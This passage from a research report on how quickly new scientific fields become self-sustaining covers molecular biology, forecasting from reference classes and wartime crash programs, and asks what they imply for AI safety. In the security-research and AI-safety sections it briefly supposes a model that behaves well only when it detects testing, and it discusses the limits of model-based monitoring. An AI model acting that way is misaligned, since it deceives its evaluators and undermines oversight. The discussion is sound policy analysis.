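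This is only partly independent support for Snodin's finding about scientific opposition. The two findings share one of their two cases, because molecular nanotechnology is the same field as atomically precise manufacturing.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

The program that comes closest to the field-builder's ideal began in 1933. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, believed that biology was falling behind physics and chemistry because it lacked their precise laboratory tools. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, he visited laboratories across the US and Europe and used fellowships and grants to draw skilled experimenters into work on biological problems. The Rockefeller Archive Center says that he and his staff looked for people whose work already crossed disciplines, and found them through contacts made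 by earlier Rockefeller boards. The California Institute of Technology and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala received major grants.

Weaver brought in people who already knew how to do difficult measurements, which ought to be about the quickest way to staff a field. He took a while to name the field, trying "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and by 1938 he was writing of a new branch of science called molecular biology. In the mid-1940s, more than ten years into the program, scientists who switched from physics or biochemistry still considered the move a gamble, according to *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*.

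According to the Rockefeller Foundation, the program closed in 1951, after 18 years. Weaver argued for winding it down because government and industry were by then paying for the work. This is almost exactly what Snodin and Kinniment mean by self-sustaining, and 18 years is also their median. The field became self-sustaining before it produced its most famous result, the structure of DNA, in 1953.

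*A Report on Scientific Branch Creation* counts 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965. Fifteen went to people the foundation had supported, on average more than nineteen years before the prize. This is stronger evidence that the foundation spotted talent early than that its money caused the discoveries. According to Kohler's *The Management of Science*, the large private foundations were the most significant patrons of academic science in the US before the Second World War. Government and industry spent more, but on research they designed and carried out themselves. If one foundation supported many of the promising people in a small field, most of the later winners would have had its grants whether or not the grants led to their discoveries. Prizes also often come years after the work, so nineteen years overstates the wait for results.

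The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly". Donors have reason to like that account, and historians of biology have argued for decades about how much of it is true. Even if it is accurate, a capable manager with good contacts, trained recruits and few rival patrons needed 18 years to establish the field, though with a world war in the middle. That supports the pessimist's first premise and weakens the view that recruiting experts makes the interval short.

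Other fields fall into a similar range by commonly used landmarks. These landmarks are rough, and a historian could move most of the dates by several years.

| Field | Beginning | Sign that it could support itself | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 1956, a symposium at MIT | 1979, a scientific society, after the Sloan Foundation began a funding program | 23 |
| Behavioral economics | 1979, Kahneman and Tversky's paper on how people weigh risks | 2002, Kahneman's Nobel Prize, after years of support from the Sloan and Russell Sage foundations | 23 |
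| Nanotechnology (the kind chemists and materials scientists do) | 1981, the scanning tunneling microscope | 2000, the US national program | 19 |
| Quantum information | 1980, Paul Benioff's model of a quantum computer | 1996, the first US call for research proposals | 16 |

A Nobel Prize is a late sign of maturity, so behavioral economics was probably an established field well before 2002. Neither Snodin and Kinniment nor Muehlhauser included a field that developed under wartime pressure, as operations research did.

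### From discovery to use

Fusion is an extreme case of a field that supports itself for decades before outsiders can use its results. The best measurements of that delay come from medicine. In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced treatments studied in very highly cited clinical papers back to their first descriptions. The median time from first description to highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half took between 14 and 44.

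The median wait of 24 years covers only treatments that succeeded. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and two colleagues had earlier started from promising discoveries instead, using 101 articles that leading basic-science journals published between 1979 and 1983, each claiming that a discovery had real medical promise. About twenty years later, five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in wide use. The typical promising result had still not produced a licensed treatment. A funder choosing among new ideas doesn't know which will succeed, just as someone reading those 101 articles in 1983 would not have known.

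Medical research is often said to take 17 years to reach patients. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed the studies behind this figure and found that they used different start and end points, so their agreement on 17 is less impressive than it sounds.

Industry can be quicker. In 1991 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported an average lag of about seven years between academic research and the first commercial use of new products and processes that depended on it. His survey of large American firms covered only research from the previous fifteen years, so the average excludes slower cases.

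AI safety is probably closer to Mansfield's firms than to medicine. A new way of training or monitoring a model doesn't have to pass clinical trials, so a company could adopt it within weeks. The slow part is showing that the method works on models more capable than those its inventors tested. Medicine's long waits come partly from the same difficulty, since a drug that works in mice may not work in people.

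Adding any of these lags to the 18-year median would be a mistake, because the two periods can overlap, as they did with Shor's algorithm. For RNA vaccines, one period followed the other. The field became self-sustaining in 2005, and the public got its first RNA vaccines fifteen years later, during a pandemic.

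## How the choice of cases and start dates changes the answer

The median of 18 years comes from a list of fields that two people chose and dated themselves. The pessimist's third premise is that AI safety, which isn't on the list, will develop at about the pace of other engineered fields, so the pessimist's forecast also depends on those choices.

### The fields missing from the list

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons only from cases that lasted or succeeded. A field that fails leaves a few papers, no textbook and nobody with much reason to write its history, so a search for fields mostly turns up successes. Snodin and Kinniment struggled to find fields that had made some progress and then stalled, which probably helps explain why only two of their ten were not yet self-sustaining. Muehlhauser looked for cases in his employer's earlier work on the history of philanthropy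 and in *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, among other places. His collection includes cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but those are famous failures. He probably would not have found a field that three people abandoned after six years.

The estimate of 50% by year 19 comes from the five of ten fields that were established by then. If, hypothetically, another twenty fields had started and died out without leaving a record, the true share would be 5 out of 30, or 17%. The Kaplan-Meier estimator can't correct for this, because nobody can include a field that left no record. It also assumes that a field not yet established when the study ended has the same prospects as any other unestablished field of that age. That is optimistic for SENS and atomically precise manufacturing, both of which mainstream scientists opposed.

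A list of fields can also miss quick successes. Snodin and Kinniment favored fairly large fields, partly because information on them was easier to find, and Snodin warns that "big" technologies may progress more slowly than others. A technique that a few laboratories adopt within three years, and that then becomes an ordinary part of chemistry or statistics, doesn't look much like a field with its own history. If the list had missed ten such cases, each established in five years, the median for all twenty fields would be five years.

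A sample that omits failed fields overstates a new field's chance of success, and one that omits quick successes overstates how long success takes. AI safety has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, so it is unlikely to disappear without a trace, and the missing quick successes probably matter more in its case. The estimate of 18 years for a field to become established is therefore more likely to be too long than too short.

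A larger sample collected the same way would not help. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 major fields to the methods and tools that made them possible. But all of those fields became major, so we can't tell from this sample how many powerful new methods did not produce a major field. Snodin says his own figures are definitely not forecasts for a typical field and suggests reading them as facts about ten particular technologies.

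### When the clock starts

A reader of Snodin's report noticed that clean meat, the slowest field, seemed to be dated from when someone first had the idea, while genetic circuits, the fastest, seemed to be dated from much later in its development. The reader suspected that this difference was the main reason they were at opposite ends of the list. Snodin replied that both fields were dated from the first deliberate work, and that as far as he and Kinniment knew, nobody was working on genetic circuits until long after van Eelen began working on clean meat.

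The reply is fair, but other reasonable rules would give very different intervals. If clean meat starts with its first sustained laboratory research, around 2000, its interval falls from 63 years to 13, and the median for the eight established fields falls from 18 to 16.5. If genetic circuits starts with Jacob and Monod's proposal, its interval is 39 years and the median rises to 22.5. With both changes the median is 18 again, but clean meat becomes the fastest field on the list and genetic circuits the slowest. The median is therefore fairly robust, but the extremes are not, and anyone arguing that a field can take off in five years or languish for sixty has to rely on the extremes.

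The starting date matters much more when someone applies the figures to AI safety. Suppose the field began in 2016, just after the first large grants, or in 2000, with the founding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survival estimate then gives these chances that it will be established:

| Start | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2030, if not yet established in 2026 | By 2040, if not yet established in 2026 |
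|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 44% |

The zeros appear because none of the ten fields became established between years 6 and 15, or between years 27 and 62. The 10% for a 2016 start comes entirely from genetic circuits, and a field on the same schedule would have been established by 2021. The 70% for a 2000 start comes entirely from fields that took 26 years or less, which for AI safety would mean by 2026. Both figures for 2030 therefore estimate the chance that AI safety is already established, not the chance that it will become established in the next four years.

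A forecast of exactly zero isn't credible. With only ten cases, the estimate moves in steps, and a small change in the data can shift AI safety from one step to another. If the field began in 2001 rather than 2000 and is still not established, its estimated chance of becoming established by 2030 is 40% instead of zero. If it began in 2016, redating clean meat to 2000 raises that chance from zero to 11%.

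Pooling the data smooths out the steps. The ten fields spent a combined 259 years not yet established, and eight became established in that time, a rate of about 3% a year. At that rate, a field that is not established today has about a 12% chance of becoming established by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2040, regardless of when it began. But this assumes that a field is as likely to become established in its second year as in its twentieth, and the data provide little support for that.

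Someone who uses Snodin and Kinniment's intervals should also use their rule for the starting date. If one medical student tinkering in the 1950s was enough to start clean meat, a small nonprofit was enough to start AI safety in 2000. Starting AI safety in 2015 or 2016, when substantial funding arrived, is also sensible, but then the other fields should start when their substantial funding arrived. Clean meat would start around 2004, when Matheny began to organize support for it, and its interval would be nine years. Combining the 18-year median with a 2016 start counts the early years for every field except AI safety.

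The calculation is not useful if AI safety is already self-sustaining, as its recent growth might suggest. Snodin says something similar about another of his predictors. Studying a field is a better way to find out whether it is self-sustaining now than inferring the answer from other fields. A pessimist who accepted that AI safety is established would have to argue that it will *mature* too late, and the 18-year figure does not measure that.

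A reader of Snodin's report pointed out that a field could get huge sums from companies that want to influence researchers, perhaps to avoid regulation. Such a field would pass the test for being self-sustaining, but might do less good than one that depended on a few well-meaning funders. This is a real possibility for AI safety, since AI companies pay for a good deal of the research.

### Forecasting from similar cases

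The pessimist is using reference-class forecasting, a recognized method that predicts how a new case will turn out from the record of similar past cases. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a project tend to focus on its details and ignore how similar projects went, so they underestimate costs and delays.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. She then works out how outcomes in that class were distributed and estimates where the new project falls in that distribution, without trying to predict what specifically will go wrong.

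Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

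The expert could count the teams that gave up, which historians of scientific fields mostly can't do. He also had cases that closely resembled his own, which is important. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers on the method and found generally favorable but mixed results. In one study of construction, it beat rival methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. In another, of 52 projects, matching on more features made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because it left fewer cases. A test of the method on Hong Kong roadworks compared 25 projects with 863 similar ones, while anyone forecasting the growth of a technology field has ten cases.

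A pessimistic forecast can also lead funders to reject good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. Reference-class forecasts would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and would not have improved the portfolio's overall economic performance. A funder who abandons AI safety because other fields took 18 years similarly risks giving up on worthwhile work.

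Flyvbjerg says that the method may miss outcomes without precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He isn't very worried about this because most projects use well-known technology, but AI safety does not.

### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should forecast the distant future by finding a class of similar cases, instead of picturing what will happen. According to the LessWrong page *inside outside view*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that favors its own conclusion. Yudkowsky accepts that the method works well for predicting when students will finish their Christmas shopping. He thinks it works when you have a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than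 they differ from one another.

The ten technology fields differ a great deal, with waits ranging from 5 to 63 years. But unlike AI safety, all ten set out to build something, so by Yudkowsky's standard they are at best a doubtful reference class.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, argues that people first used "outside view" to mean reference-class forecasting, then stretched it to cover extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He argues that this gives these other methods the good reputation of the original, and he wants people to name the method they are using. He describes an *analogy* as like a reference class with lower standards, because the sample can be small and the similarities weak. A critic who reviewed the post agreed that people should be more specific, but thought banning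 the phrase went too far because it still marks a useful distinction.

One answer to the tennis objection is that forecasters in prediction tournaments also have to choose among reference classes, since any election or coup belongs to dozens of them, and the best forecasters still do well. But tournament questions usually resolve within a few years, so forecasters find out which classes worked. Nobody will get that kind of feedback on the growth of AI safety before they have to act.

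### Five candidates for AI safety

| Class | How AI safety resembles it | How AI safety differs | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields that build a technology | Funders and enthusiasts set out to create it | It has no device to finish | 18 years to become established (median) |
| Safety engineering | It tries to make other people's products safe | The products change every few months | Decades |
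| Wartime programs | It has a deadline and high stakes | No single authority can give orders or buy the results | Three to five years |
| Security research | Its methods may have to work against an intelligent opponent | It has no long record of known attacks | Four years for one result, after two decades of groundwork |
| Subfields of machine learning | It has the same people, tools and quick experiments | It needs outsiders to trust the results | About five years to become large |

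Only the 18-year figure comes from a systematic count. The others each come from one or two cases, so they are analogies in Kokotajlo's sense.

Safety engineering is the class whose purpose is closest to that of AI safety. Researchers in both fields study machines that other people make and profit from, and depend on manufacturers and regulators to adopt their findings. Progress in safety engineering has often been slow. In 1975 the US government published the first full study that estimated the probabilities of serious reactor accidents, but its nuclear regulator didn't adopt a general policy of using such methods until 1995. Reactors changed little in that time, whereas AI models change every few months. If AI safety moves at the pace of safety engineering, it will take longer to mature than the pessimist assumes.

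Cryptographers design codes for opponents who will try to break them, and AI safety researchers may face a similar problem if a model behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. In 1997 the US standards agency asked the world's cryptographers for a new cipher. They submitted candidates, spent years attacking one another's designs, and had a finished standard by 2001 that is still in use. As with genetic circuits, most of the groundwork came before this short interval. Cryptographers could work so fast because they had about two decades of open research behind them, including a shared understanding of what counts as a successful attack. AI safety researchers don't yet have an equivalent.

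The wartime programs have the same complication, and their governments could also move people and factories at will. Nobody in AI safety has that power, and its funders can't order an AI company to share a model or adopt a method.

Subfields of machine learning are the closest match for the daily work of AI safety. An experiment on a model may take days, and many of the researchers could move between safety and other AI research without retraining. The history of adversarial examples shows how fast such a subfield can grow. In 2013 researchers reported that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify it. Five years later the subject had a large literature and many proposed defenses. Then Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six of them completely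 and a seventh in part.

An optimist can choose machine learning as the reference class and a pessimist can choose safety engineering, a practice Yudkowsky complains about. They could make progress by asking what slows AI safety research. If it is the speed of experiments, machine learning is the better guide, and AI safety could grow several times faster than the technology fields did. If it is the time needed to show outsiders that a method will hold up, quick experiments help much less. Researchers working on adversarial examples could also run quick experiments, but after five years they had few reliable defenses.

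## Crash programs in war and epidemic

The Second World War is the best-known evidence against the pessimist's fourth premise, that money, recruits and new organizations cannot shorten the interval by much. In five years the US government paid scientists to develop microwave radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb, and the armed forces used all three before the war ended. People who call for a "Manhattan Project" on a peacetime problem usually have this record in mind. They want a *crash program*, a large, expensive, centrally directed effort to solve a stated problem quickly.

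The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb by taking over research that a less famous agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, had started. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) reconstructs how the office worked from its contracts and its leaders' accounts.

### How the wartime office worked

In June 1940, as France fell, the engineer Vannevar Bush and a few other senior scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research. It began with eight members. The federal government had never before paid outsiders for research on a large scale. A year later the committee became part of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development, which also had a branch for medicine. At its peak the office had about 1,500 staff. In all it spent $536 million, roughly $7.5 billion in today's money, on more than 2,500 contracts, mostly with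 firms and universities.

Most of the problems came from the armed forces. The office's specialists worked with officers who knew the problem in the field, and wrote a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. Contractors often started on a letter of intent, weeks or months before they signed a contract. The medical branch invited laboratories to send in their own proposals, and panels of outside experts graded them, an early form of peer review.

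The office wanted the best results in the shortest time, so it preferred contractors who needed little new staff or equipment. To find them, it surveyed American universities in the summer of 1940. The money therefore went to few places, with MIT receiving 23% and Caltech 17%. By October 1941, before the US entered the war, 78% of the country's leading physicists had taken part in the office's research.

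The contracts paid for research rather than for a finished device. A contractor agreed to investigate a problem and report by a set date, often six months away, and could expect an extension if the work went well. The office also paid generously toward overhead. When several companies refused to sign because the government would control their inventions, the office let most firms keep their patents in return for a free license for national defense.

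The office often paid for several approaches at once when nobody knew which would work. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, Gross and Sampat (2021) argue that this makes sense in a crisis because spending too little does far more damage than spending too much. The office passed progress reports between competing groups, exchanged results with the British, and found manufacturers for trial batches. It also sent scientists to the front, because soldiers who tested new devices on their own often misused them or drew the wrong conclusions.

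### Radar

Physicists had known since the 1880s that radio waves bounce off objects, and several countries had working radar by the late 1930s. Those sets used long waves, which needed large antennas. Microwaves would allow a set small enough for an aircraft, but nobody could generate them with enough power until British physicists built the cavity magnetron, a new kind of transmitter tube, in early 1940. A British mission brought one to the US that autumn.

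The office responded by creating the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, a *mission organization*, which is a body with its own staff and direction set up to reach one technical goal. Work began on 10 November 1940, months before the contract was final. Perhaps 20 scientists started the laboratory, and by January 1941 they were tracking planes over Boston from the roofs of MIT buildings. By late 1942, American warships were using microwave radar in night battles off Guadalcanal. The laboratory eventually employed more than 4,000 people.

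Gross and Sampat think radar suited a single large laboratory because the parts of a radar set have to work together. The laboratory gave other contractors only work that was easy to separate, and sent staff to factories to help with production. Radar jamming turned out to be a separate problem with its own security rules, so in 1942 the office moved it to Harvard under Frederick Terman, an engineer from Stanford. About 100 people moved with him, and the new laboratory grew to 800, partly by retraining biologists and chemists as radar technicians.

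The Radiation Laboratory's field continued after the laboratory closed at the end of the war. The laboratory left behind trained people, manufacturers who knew the technology, and a military that wanted more of it. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, credit the laboratory with helping to create the postwar radar and electronics industries. A crash program can therefore speed up a whole field as well as produce a usable result, provided somebody keeps buying the technology afterwards.

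### Fission

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. Bush's committee took over a small uranium program in June 1940, only a year and a half after the discovery. At least two members doubted whether the committee should assign scarce physicists to it. A panel of outside physicists recommended a much bigger effort in the spring of 1941 but warned that it would take years. Roosevelt told Bush to proceed that October.

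A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium. The office pursued three ways of separating the uranium and two kinds of reactor. In 1942 its scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five methods before they knew whether any would work. The first reactor ran in Chicago that December, but it would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The program dropped two of the five methods in 1943, and the office handed the rest to the Army that May. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima in August 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission and five years after the committee took over.

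Fission is the strongest case against the fourth premise, because the program had to do much of its own science. Germany, where fission was discovered, is a rough comparison. It started its own uranium project in 1939, but by 1942 German army officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The US spent about $2 billion on its program and employed more than 100,000 people. Money and organization don't explain the whole difference, since many of the best nuclear physicists had fled Europe for Britain and the US, and Germany was under bombardment, but they probably explain a meaningful part of it.

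The US program still built on about forty years of research on radioactivity. By the spring of 1940, two physicists in Britain could already estimate on paper how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Their figure was much too low, but they knew what they were trying to build and what would count as success.

### Penicillin and malaria

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mold produced a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. A decade later a team in Oxford led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified it, but could not make enough to test properly. Florey went to the US for help in 1941.

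The office's medical leaders thought that chemists would soon learn to make penicillin artificially, and focused their research on that. They signed up nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Some of the scientists promised results within months, but the molecule proved unexpectedly complicated. The office shut the program down once factories could grow enough of the natural drug. Chemists did not synthesize penicillin until 1957.

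The less glamorous method, growing more mold, succeeded. The office paid for little of this research. It persuaded reluctant companies to take part, passed information between them, and helped them get equipment and relief from antitrust law. Companies made 40 million units of penicillin a month in 1942, 117.5 billion in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At about a million units per patient, monthly output rose from enough for 40 patients to enough for nearly 650,000. Army doctors were treating wounded soldiers with penicillin by 1943.

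The same office succeeded in improving fermentation of the drug, which Department of Agriculture scientists already understood, but failed in the same years to synthesize it, which needed chemistry that nobody had yet worked out. The synthesis effort may also have delayed production by fermentation, because some companies allegedly hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug would make worthless.

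The malaria program also ended up relying on a drug that already existed. Japan captured most of the world's quinine, the standard treatment, when it took Java in 1942. German chemists had invented a substitute, atabrine, about a decade earlier, but soldiers disliked its side effects, which included yellow skin. The office coordinated tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The best of them, chloroquine, which a German chemist had made in 1934, arrived too late for the war. Troops instead used atabrine, after researchers showed in 1943 that it was safe and effective and General MacArthur ordered his men to take it. Malaria cases fell sharply by 1944. Some of the program's speed came from practices that would not be allowed today, including drug tests on prisoners and people in institutions.

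| Program | Prior science | Start of the program | First use in the field | Years from start to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reflection of radio waves, 1880s; cavity magnetron, 1940 | 1940 | 1942 | 2 |
| Fission | Splitting of uranium, 1938 | 1940 | 1945 | 5 |
| Penicillin | Fleming's report, 1929; purification, about 1939 | 1941 | 1943 | 2 |
| Malaria | Atabrine, early 1930s | 1941 | 1943 | 2 |

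Counting to large-scale use would add about a year to each of the shorter intervals.

Gross and Sampat conclude that urgency forced the office to rely largely on existing basic science. James Conant, Bush's deputy, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. Fission was an exception, and a wartime historian credited the Radiation Laboratory's success partly to its extensive research on fundamentals. But each of the three quickest results relied on an invention someone else had already made. The wartime programs mostly shortened the time between an invention and its use, which is not the interval the 18-year median measures.

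Money was less of a constraint than one might expect. The office spent about $157 million on radar but under $5 million on malaria and under $3 million on penicillin, though the drug companies also spent their own money.

### The war on cancer

In December 1969 campaigners told President Nixon in a full-page newspaper advertisement that he could cure cancer. They argued that the country lacked only the will and the kind of money and planning that had put men on the Moon. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act two years later, and by 1976 the National Cancer Institute's budget had roughly tripled. Some advocates hoped for a cure by that year, the 200th anniversary of American independence.

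The program copied some of the methods of wartime research. According to Mowery, Nelson and Martin's *Technology policy and global warming*, Congress pressed the government's medical research agency to run this and some other programs through contracts with stated deliverables and timetables, rather than the grants it normally used for open-ended research. But scientists didn't yet know how cancer starts. In 1976, five years into the "war", Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus came from a gene in normal cells. This finding helped establish the modern view that cancer results from damage to a cell's own genes.

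The age-adjusted US cancer death rate rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. A decline in smoking accounts for a large part of the fall. Treatments for some cancers, such as testicular cancer and childhood leukemia, improved a great deal in the 1970s, and drugs that target particular genetic faults arrived around the turn of the century. The money for the War on Cancer was well spent in many ways, but the effort failed as a crash program because it worked more like field-building and took about as long.

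The contracts were probably not at fault. Mowery and colleagues note that military agencies used the same kind of contract to fund early work on computers and semiconductors, which went very well. In that work, the agencies could say what they wanted a machine to do, and they bought it when it worked.

### A vaccine within a year

The Covid vaccines seem to have succeeded much faster than any wartime program. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. On 15 May President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, which Gross and Sampat say was explicitly modeled on the Manhattan Project. The US government backed several vaccines at once, paid for late-stage trials, promised to buy doses, and built manufacturing capacity before it knew which vaccines would work. In December a 90-year-old woman in Coventry, England, became the first person to get a Covid vaccine outside a trial.

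That vaccine came from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, which took no development money from Warp Speed but had a large advance order from it. Warp Speed did support the development of Moderna's vaccine, which US regulators authorized a week after Pfizer's. Both vaccines used messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a protein from the virus so that the immune system learns to recognize it.

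These vaccines were designed, tested and manufactured in less than a year, but the technology behind them was much older. A history published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, traces it to decades of research, much of it by people who weren't thinking about coronaviruses. The fix for RNA's side effects was already fifteen years old, and researchers working on MERS, a related disease, had learned by 2017 how to hold the key protein in the right shape. Warp Speed overlapped stages that companies normally carry out one after another to avoid building a factory for a drug that may fail, but it did not shorten the decades of research before 2020.

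HIV shows what happens when the earlier knowledge is missing. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have had far more time and money than the Covid vaccine developers did but still have no effective vaccine. Yaqub (2015), in *Variation in the dynamics and performance of industrial innovation*, compared HIV with other diseases and argued that much of the difficulty arose because researchers could not learn safely by trying vaccines directly in people and had no animal whose response reliably predicted the human one.

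Warp Speed also covered only vaccines. In an essay for the London School of Economics, Gross and Sampat point out that diagnostic tests, treatments and safety in schools had no equivalent program. Many researchers studied the same questions and left others unstudied, and nobody had the job of sorting good evidence from bad.

### When a crash program can work

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson set out conditions for quick success in "Three rules for technological fixes", a 2008 article in *Nature*. They contrasted vaccination with teaching children to read, where a century of research has produced no clear evidence of improvement, according to ASU News ("Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes").

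1. The technology must embody most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine does nearly all the work itself, even in a badly run health system, whereas a reading method depends heavily on the teacher and the child.
2. People must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Vaccinated people either catch the disease or they don't.
3. Research must improve a standardized technical core that already exists. Vaccines had one for more than two centuries, and it came from trial and error before anyone understood immunity.

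Where these conditions don't hold, Sarewitz says, officials should present research as a long-term search for knowledge with a significant chance of failure. In *The Vaccine Exception*, published later in Issues in Science and Technology, he warned against treating the Covid vaccines as a model for other problems. The benefits of masks, which seem simpler, were still uncertain after a century of study.

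The rules fit most of the cases above. Radar and natural penicillin met all three, while cancer in 1971 failed the third and arguably the first. The bomb fits less well because it had no standardized core in 1940. The program made up for this by trying five methods at enormous cost. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe the rules in their original form as a broad heuristic with disadvantages as well as advantages, which seems right. Once a program has succeeded, it is also easier to say that it started with a technical core.

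Mowery and colleagues, arguing against a Manhattan Project for climate change, add a condition about who will use the result. The government designed, funded and managed both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon program to reach a specific technical solution, and was in effect the only customer. Clean energy has to win over power companies, carmakers and farmers around the world, who already own equipment that works and will compare costs. Fossil fuel companies will also resist. Nelson co-wrote both papers, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

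A single customer isn't enough if it doesn't know what to ask for. In the 1970s Britain moved a good part of its medical research money to the health department, which was supposed to commission research as a customer would. The department lacked the expertise, and the government ended the arrangement for medical research in 1981.

### How AI safety measures up

People have called for a crash program in AI safety too, so it is worth asking how well the field meets these conditions.

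AI safety has something like a core method for today's systems. Developers train models on people's judgments of their answers, filter dangerous requests and use one model to monitor another. Researchers can improve these methods step by step, much as engineers improved radar sets. But they depend on a person or a weaker model recognizing bad behavior, and no one knows how well they will work once a model is much more capable than its overseers. On that problem, AI safety may be closer to cancer research in 1971 than to radar in 1940.

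Tests of success divide the field in a similar way. If the aim is to stop a model from helping someone break into a computer network, testers can attack the safeguards and count how often they get through. Researchers have no such measure for preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI. They can't run the equivalent of a vaccine trial, which compares people who had the vaccine with people who didn't. They also can't safely learn by releasing a dangerous system, so they have to use today's models as stand-ins. Yaqub's analysis of HIV suggests a risk in this, because today's models may resemble later ones as poorly as monkeys resembled people in HIV research.

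AI safety has an easier time finding customers than climate policy does. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so the developers of a new safety method need to persuade far fewer people than the developers of a new kind of power station. But while the armed forces badly wanted radar, an AI company will readily adopt a safety method that makes its product more useful and be much more reluctant to adopt one that delays a release. A government could act as the customer by buying or requiring safe systems, but it would need staff who can tell whether a system is safe. The British health department's experience suggests that getting such staff is the hard part.

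A crash program is therefore most promising for narrower problems, such as preventing misuse, where researchers already have methods to improve and can measure progress by counting attacks. The wartime office spent little to get rival drug companies to share results. It circulated their reports and protected them from antitrust law, and AI companies could share safety findings under similar terms. For the larger problem of controlling systems much more capable than people, funders could copy the bomb program and pay for several approaches at once, but they would have to accept that all of them might fail.

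The quickest wartime programs started with an invention already in hand and still took two years to get it into the field. That is too slow for the AI Futures Project's November forecast. The expert panel's median forecast would leave time for several programs in a row, and for the basic research that should come first.

### What the case histories leave out

Gross and Sampat studied four programs out of dozens, and chose them to illustrate different ways of organizing research rather than at random. The office had 26 divisions, panels and special sections for weapons and equipment alone. Histories of the war are also open to survivorship bias, and probably make crash programs look more reliable than they are. Few people remember, for example, a project run outside the office to drop bats carrying small firebombs on Japanese cities, which the US military abandoned in 1944 after spending about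 $2 million. Gross and Sampat list as an open question whether there are examples of failed crisis programs and what could be learned from them. The effort to make synthetic penicillin would be one, and they know about it partly because the natural drug succeeded.

The fullest accounts come from the people in charge, including Bush and Conant, who had reason to think well of their own methods. They also had favorable conditions that a peacetime program would struggle to reproduce. American industry was running at full capacity and out of reach of enemy bombs. Nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. The research world was small enough that Bush's circle knew most of its best people, who were already trained. Judging how much it helps to bring in outside experts without a war requires statistics rather than anecdotes.

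The histories establish that the wartime programs were fast, but we can only guess how long the same results would have taken without the office. Britain already had radar and the magnetron, and Florey was looking for drug companies before the office's medical branch had properly started. Penicillin would surely have reached hospitals eventually, perhaps five or ten years later.

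## Operations research, 1937 to the 1950s

The Second World War produced a new field, operations research (called operational research in Britain), as well as things a government could order, such as radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb. Its practitioners collect data on how an organization works, such as an air force hunting submarines, and calculate how it could do better with what it already has. The field had no name in 1937, but by 1953 it had professional societies, journals and a textbook. It is probably the best example of a field, rather than a device, that arose in a few years.

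### From Bawdsey to the Admiralty

British scientists began building radar in 1935 and soon learned that they also needed a way to use its reports. A station could misplace an aircraft by as much as 20 miles, and stations often contradicted one another, so someone had to combine their reports and guide fighters to the bombers within minutes. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), a team at Biggin Hill airfield started working out how to do this in 1936 and took up to two years. At Bawdsey, the radar research station on the Suffolk coast, E. C. Williams led a small group that studied how to combine the reports. The group also found that air force staff with six months' practice operated the sets better than the scientists did.

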